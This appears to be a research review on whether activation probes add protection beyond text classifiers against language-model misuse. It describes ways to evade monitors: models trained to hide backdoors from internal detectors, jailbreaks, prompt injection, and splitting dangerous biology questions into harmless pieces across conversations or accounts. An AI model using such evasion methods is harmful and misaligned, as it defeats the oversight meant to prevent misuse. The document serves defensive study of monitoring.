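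Repeating the fourth group's test with different feedback would show how much secrecy helps. Attackers would see both scores in one version, separate verdicts in another, and in a third only a refusal that is the same whichever safeguard triggers it. If the joint bypass rate were low only in the third version, the protection would depend mainly on keeping the scores hidden.

A smaller experiment could start with existing attacks, such as Sel and colleagues' encoded answers. Running their probes and the text classifiers on the same answers would give a joint bypass rate for that attack, but not for one designed to fool both.

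## Whether harmful output must leave a readable trace in activations

A language model computes every word of its reply from its activations, so it may seem that a harmful reply must leave a trace in them. If a probe could always find that trace, no attack could get past the probe, and so none could get past a probe paired with a text classifier. Bailey and colleagues describe a version of this hope, that a monitor reading activations might catch harm at its source because activations cause the output.

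The argument that harmful output must leave a readable trace conflates three claims. The first is that the activations contain the information that determines the output. The second is that some monitor could detect harm from that information. The third, which is the one that matters to a company, is that a single monitor that takes little compute and has fixed weights and a fixed threshold can detect harm at a low false positive rate while an attacker tries to prevent it. The argument from cause and effect supports only the first claim.

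### From information to detection

To choose the next token, the model multiplies its last-layer activation h by a matrix W, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

P(next token) = softmax(W·h)

A language model takes each token it chooses as its next input, so someone with a full record of the activations could recover the whole reply and give it to a text classifier. Every harmful reply leaves a trace in this sense, but a monitor that worked this way would be no better than the text classifier.

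A linear probe can fail to detect harm even when the activations contain all the information needed to identify it. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, and a request is harmful when both have the same sign. The harmful activations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the harmless ones are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Multiplying the two numbers separates the groups perfectly, giving 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. But every linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5, because it can raise the score of one harmful activation only by lowering the score of the other.

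Even a probe that ranks requests well may have no single threshold that works in every setting. For example, harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, draws a similar distinction between whether information is present and whether a fixed threshold can use it. The paper tests a tool that describes an activation in English and then converts the description back into an activation. In all 320 comparisons, the correct description matched the original activation better than descriptions from other conversations did. It matched better than a near-copy containing one false claim only 60.2% of the time. That second test covered 35 conversations and had a standard error of 6.7 points, so the result is compatible with guessing. The tool could identify which conversation an activation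 came from but did not reliably distinguish a true detail from a false one. The paper tested only this one tool, which nobody had trained to make that distinction.

An attacker makes detection even harder. Even if some monitor could catch each attack, a single monitor might not catch them all. Bailey and colleagues' retrained probes caught every past attack but kept missing new ones.

### How one answer can have many internal states

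Suppose an activation has three numbers, and the later layers use only the sum of the first two. In the activations (1, 1, 0), (2, 0, 5) and (−3, 5, −2), the first two numbers sum to 2, so all three activations lead to the same answer. If the third number is usually near 0 for harmful requests and near 5 for harmless ones, a probe can classify ordinary traffic well using only that number. An attacker who changes it from 0 to 5 evades the probe and still gets the same answer.

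A probe that read the sum would be much harder to fool, because changing the sum would also change the answer. How hard a probe is to fool therefore depends on how closely its evidence matches what the rest of the model needs to produce the harmful text. Bailey and colleagues' attacks suggest that the match is often loose, because a broad range of activations can lead to the same behaviour.

The results also show a limit, since hiding from monitors on more layers made the model's SQL code wrong more often. The toy example suggests that this happens because an attacker can change only what the later layers ignore. Monitoring many layers leaves fewer places to make those changes undetected, and the last layer still has to produce the right words.

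### Four kinds of internal detector

The best evidence that hiding is difficult comes from *Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation*, in which Chaudhary and Barez tested four kinds of detector together. They gave five open models a backdoor that made them behave harmfully when the prompt contained a trigger, then trained the models to hide it.

The detectors were trained only on harmless inputs. The main versions used attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. A linear detector measured how far a pattern was from the harmless average along the main directions in which harmless patterns vary. An autoencoder and a variational autoencoder, both neural networks, compressed each pattern and then reconstructed it, which they do poorly for unusual patterns. A covariance detector used the same kind of distance as Bailey and colleagues' simplest anomaly detector. The system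 flagged an input if any of the four detectors flagged it.

One form of evasion training made the patterns for harmful and harmless inputs more alike, and another targeted the autoencoder. The table shows the share of harmful inputs that each detector flagged in two of the models. The paper calls this share accuracy, but it appears to be recall.

| Model and evasion training | Linear | Variational autoencoder | Covariance | Autoencoder | Any of the four |
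|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, none | 27% | 18% | 24% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-2, similar patterns | 4% | 39% | 66% | 37% | 78% |
| Llama-2, against the autoencoder | 27% | 12% | 26% | 98% | 98% |
| Llama-3, none | 19% | 3% | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3, similar patterns | 96% | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3, against the autoencoder | 6% | 4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

After Llama-3 learned to make its patterns similar, the linear detector caught far more harmful inputs. Chaudhary and Barez think the information had moved from a form that only a curved boundary can separate to one that a linear detector can separate. They conclude that hiding from all four kinds of detector would require removing the information, which would also damage the harmful ability.

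No evasion in the study fooled every detector completely, but some harmful inputs got past all four. In Llama-2, the share of harmful inputs that did so rose from 7% to 22% when the model learned to make its patterns similar. If the detectors' misses had been independent, the share would have been about 13%.

Neither form of training targeted all four detectors at once. When Bailey and colleagues trained a backdoored model against probes and anomaly detectors together, it fooled all of them. Both experiments also changed the model's weights, which a customer who only types prompts cannot do.

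The detectors may also have flagged many harmless inputs. For Llama-3, the paper reports that the four detectors together caught every harmful input, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.72. If a detector catches every harmful input while flagging a share f of harmless ones, each harmful input scores above at least 1 − f of the harmless ones, so the AUROC is at least 1 − f. If the reported detection rate and AUROC describe the same scores, the detectors therefore flagged at least 28% of harmless inputs. Another table in the paper gives the combined AUROC as 100%, so the actual false positive rate is unclear.

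The detectors had more trouble with a second set of backdoors that made models write insecure code. The difference in how well the autoencoder could rebuild harmful and harmless inputs was much smaller, at 0.009 instead of 0.179. Chaudhary and Barez lowered the threshold from 2 to 0.5 standard deviations above the harmless average, and report 79% to 86% accuracy. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution, one detector at that threshold would flag about 31% of harmless inputs. The paper's discussion of limitations puts every method below 38% on this set, which contradicts the reported accuracy.

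### Monitors without the original computation

All four detectors read activations from the run they were judging. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tests how much that matters by comparing monitors given activations from the original run with monitors given activations from altered versions of the same exchange.

Their main task was to detect sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Four models with 12 to 32 billion parameters read stories from people asking whether they had been in the wrong. Each prompt included the user's own opinion as a hint, and the model answered yes or no with a single letter. The researchers also ran each story without the hint. They kept only the cases in which the model agreed with the hint, and the monitor had to determine whether the answer would have been different without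 it. Because every visible answer matched the hint, the answer alone could not show whether the hint had changed it.

In the second task, two of the models decided whether to accept a proposed change to a program. The material they retrieved contained a prompt injection, an instruction to accept the change. The monitor had to determine whether a model that accepted the change would have rejected it without the injection. The two larger models accepted nearly everything or rejected nearly everything, so the researchers left them out.

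Each monitor was an adapter, a small set of extra weights that switched on only after the exchange had ended. It answered a yes-or-no question about the model's behaviour and could use the stored results of the model's computation for the whole exchange. Oldfield and colleagues tested whether such a monitor could detect something absent from the text by randomly adding a fixed vector to the activations or subtracting it. The monitors learned to distinguish the two cases, more reliably when the vector was large.

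The researchers then made three altered versions of each exchange. A paraphrase kept the meaning but changed the wording. A "serialized" version kept the exact text but put the whole exchange into one user message. A "system-prompted" version kept the text and chat format but began with a note explaining that the exchange was a replay. The same model processed each version, which gave different activations. The researchers trained separate monitors on each version to predict what the model had done in the original run.

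The table shows how much higher AUROC was for monitors with the original activations. In every row, the strongest control kept the exact text.

| Model | Task | AUROC, original activations | Advantage over paraphrase | Advantage over strongest control (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Sycophancy | 0.96 | 0.084 | 0.010 (0.003 to 0.018) |
| Qwen3-32B | Sycophancy | 0.97 | 0.074 | 0.014 (0.009 to 0.019) |
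| Gemma-4-12B | Sycophancy | 0.98 | 0.067 | 0.004 (−0.002 to 0.010) |
| Gemma-4-31B | Sycophancy | 0.97 | 0.102 | 0.009 (0.005 to 0.014) |
| Qwen3-14B | Prompt injection | 0.94 | 0.058 | 0.011 (0.002 to 0.019) |
| Gemma-4-12B | Prompt injection | 0.80 | 0.022 | 0.009 (0.000 to 0.019) |

The original activations improved the monitor's performance by at most 0.014 over the strongest control. Changing the wording usually reduced performance much more than changing the context around the same words. Part of that drop was unavoidable because the model sometimes behaved differently after a paraphrase, while the monitor still had to predict the original behaviour.

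The control for Qwen3-32B misranked about four in 100 pairs of cases, so an advantage of 0.014 means roughly 30% fewer misranked pairs. That could be useful, but the paper doesn't report recall at a low false positive rate, which would show the benefit in practice.

A much simpler monitor also did well on sycophancy, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.96. It used only the difference between the log-probabilities of the two possible answers in the original run, since a model that barely prefers the hinted answer might well have chosen the other one without the hint. On the prompt injection task, its AUROC was 0.82 for Gemma-4-12B, slightly above the trained monitor's, but only 0.56 for Qwen3-14B.

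### The probe as a second reader

These results bear on whether a probe adds different evidence to a text classifier. A probe could help because it detects something about how the model produced a particular answer, or because the protected model processes text well and the probe uses the information it extracts. If monitors do almost as well when the model only rereads the exchange in another format, most of their success probably comes from the model's reading of the text.

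Bailey and colleagues' reply probes fit this explanation. They were trained on harmful answers that Llama-3 had only read, but they still caught most of the ones it wrote. Oldfield and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ashuach and colleagues, in which probes could often predict from a model's activations whether it would answer a question correctly, when the model had read only a description of the nouns and entities in the question.

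A probe can still be valuable because it uses a second model's processing of the text. A model that has learned a private code can decode messages that its text classifier cannot, and a probe on that model can use the decoded information. The low correlation between the scores of Anthropic's probe and text classifier could likewise arise because the scores depend on two different models.

There is reason to expect the original computation to matter even less for detecting misuse. Denamganaï argues that a monitor with both the transcript and the activations can outperform an ideal reader of the transcript only on facts that the transcript leaves uncertain. The transcript often leaves it uncertain whether a hint changed the model's answer, but a reply is usually enough to determine whether it contains usable instructions for making a weapon. A probe can still outperform an actual text classifier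 at detecting such instructions, because no actual classifier is an ideal reader.

The original activations may help more against jailbreaks than they do on average. Oldfield and colleagues separated out the 13% to 17% of sycophancy test cases in which paraphrasing the story changed the correct label. All the monitors did worse on these cases, and the AUROC of the simple monitor based on answer probabilities was up to 0.275 lower than on the rest. But the original activations often gave a larger advantage on these cases than they did overall. A successful jailbreak also changes behaviour through wording, since the model refuses the plain request and answers the disguised one. If the pattern carries over, the average advantage of 0.014 would understate how much the original activations help against jailbreaks. However, each test set had only about 125 to 170 of these cases, and none involved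 misuse.

Oldfield and colleagues also found that the original activations helped when the monitor had to predict the effect of a hint the model had not yet received. These activations may therefore contain information about how easily the model can be swayed, as well as about the answer it gave. The researchers tested this in only one model and don't claim to know why the original activations help.

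The experiments do not closely match how companies use probes. The answers were single letters, the models wrote no reasoning, and the monitors were adapters with access to the whole exchange. A linear probe is far less able to find a weak signal in the activations, so it might gain either more or less than an adapter does from the original run.

### The same probe on another model

The controls changed the context but always used the protected model, so they can't show whether another model would have worked as well. A more direct test would compare a probe on the protected model with a probe on another, equally capable model that reads the same test transcripts, including successful jailbreaks. Both probes would have the same design, training examples and false positive rate.

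The test should run in both directions, because one of the models may be better at reading text. The table gives invented recall figures for models A and B at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Model that wrote the replies | Recall, probe on A | Recall, probe on B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 74% |
| B | 76% | 72% |

The probe on A outperforms the probe on B by 6 points on A's replies and 4 points on B's, an average of 5 points. Probing the model that wrote the reply instead of the other model therefore gains 6 points on A's replies and loses 4 on B's, an average gain of 1 point. Testing only A's replies would have made access to the original activations appear to add 6 points.

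Running a text classifier on the same transcripts would show whether the classifier shares fewer misses with the probe on the protected model or the probe on the second model. The probe on the second model might also do better against adaptive attacks, because the attacker may not have targeted that model. But running a second large model on all traffic would take much more compute, and probes are attractive because they need little.

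Recent studies come close to this comparison but do not make it. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tests whether activations improve predictions about AI agents beyond what the visible history supports. In one test, the probe reads a 7-billion-parameter model, while the text monitor combines word patterns with predictions from a 14-billion-parameter model, so the two differ in both the model and the type of monitor. In *Telling FIBS*, some agents also act as text monitors of their own episodes, which keeps the model the same but compares a trained probe with a prompted judgement. Oldfield and colleagues mention other work that tests whether a monitor on one model can predict another model's behaviour, but none that measures how either kind of monitor overlaps with a text classifier on misuse.

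### Harm spread across harmless requests

All of this assumes that the model produces harmful output. An attacker can instead divide a dangerous task into questions that are harmless on their own and combine the answers elsewhere.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much splitting questions helps an attacker who also has a weaker model with no safeguards. They wrote 50 difficult multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology that safety-trained models refused and weaker models got wrong. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly, mostly because it refused. The best of four jailbreaks raised this to 18.7%. Splitting the questions and having the weaker model combine the answers raised it to 50.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused less often, and jailbreaks worked slightly better on it than splitting did.

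The pieces were hard for a text classifier to recognise. Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of 0.71 on jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on the pieces. After training on examples of the same attacks, it reached 0.89 on the prompts and 0.76 on the pieces.

These figures depend on an unusual definition of harm. Brown and colleagues labelled a piece unsafe if the models refused the question it came from, and safe if they answered it. Two pieces could have the same wording and opposite labels, so even a perfect reader might not reach an AUROC of 1.

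The only evidence about activations is a plot for Llama-3-8B. The jailbreak prompts lay near the refused questions, while most pieces of the split questions lay near the harmless ones, especially when a question was split into many parts. The plot reduces thousands of numbers to two, so a trained probe might find a difference that the plot hides. Still, the plot gives no evidence that activations reveal anything the text does not.

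A probe also cannot distinguish between users who send the model identical text. Suppose 500 students and one attacker ask exactly the same question about proteins, each in a new conversation. The model receives the same tokens and computes the same activations for the question every time, so a probe with a fixed threshold flags all 501 people or none. A text classifier that reads only the conversation has the same problem. The activations still determine the answer, but the answer itself is harmless, and the danger comes from what the attacker does with it later.

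If all the pieces appear in one conversation, an exchange classifier or a probe may be able to connect them. Across separate conversations, the company has to link the requests itself. Brown and colleagues tested a system that kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and gave them to a language model to judge together. This raised Llama-3-70B's AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86, but the trained Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. An attacker could still drive up the false positive rate by mixing in many harmless questions. Brown and colleagues didn't try a probe on the combined history, although the same approach would allow one.

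Linking requests by user fails when the attacker uses several accounts. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes searching a larger store of queries for related requests before classifying a new one, because the company may never have the whole sequence in one place. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) examines accounts that a company cannot connect, using 91 tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same operations that the attacks need. It finds that a defence can work if ordinary users make these requests in recognisable, recurring groups while attackers keep using new accounts. If ordinary requests also come from new accounts that look the same, the defence cannot stop more attacks without blocking more harmless users.
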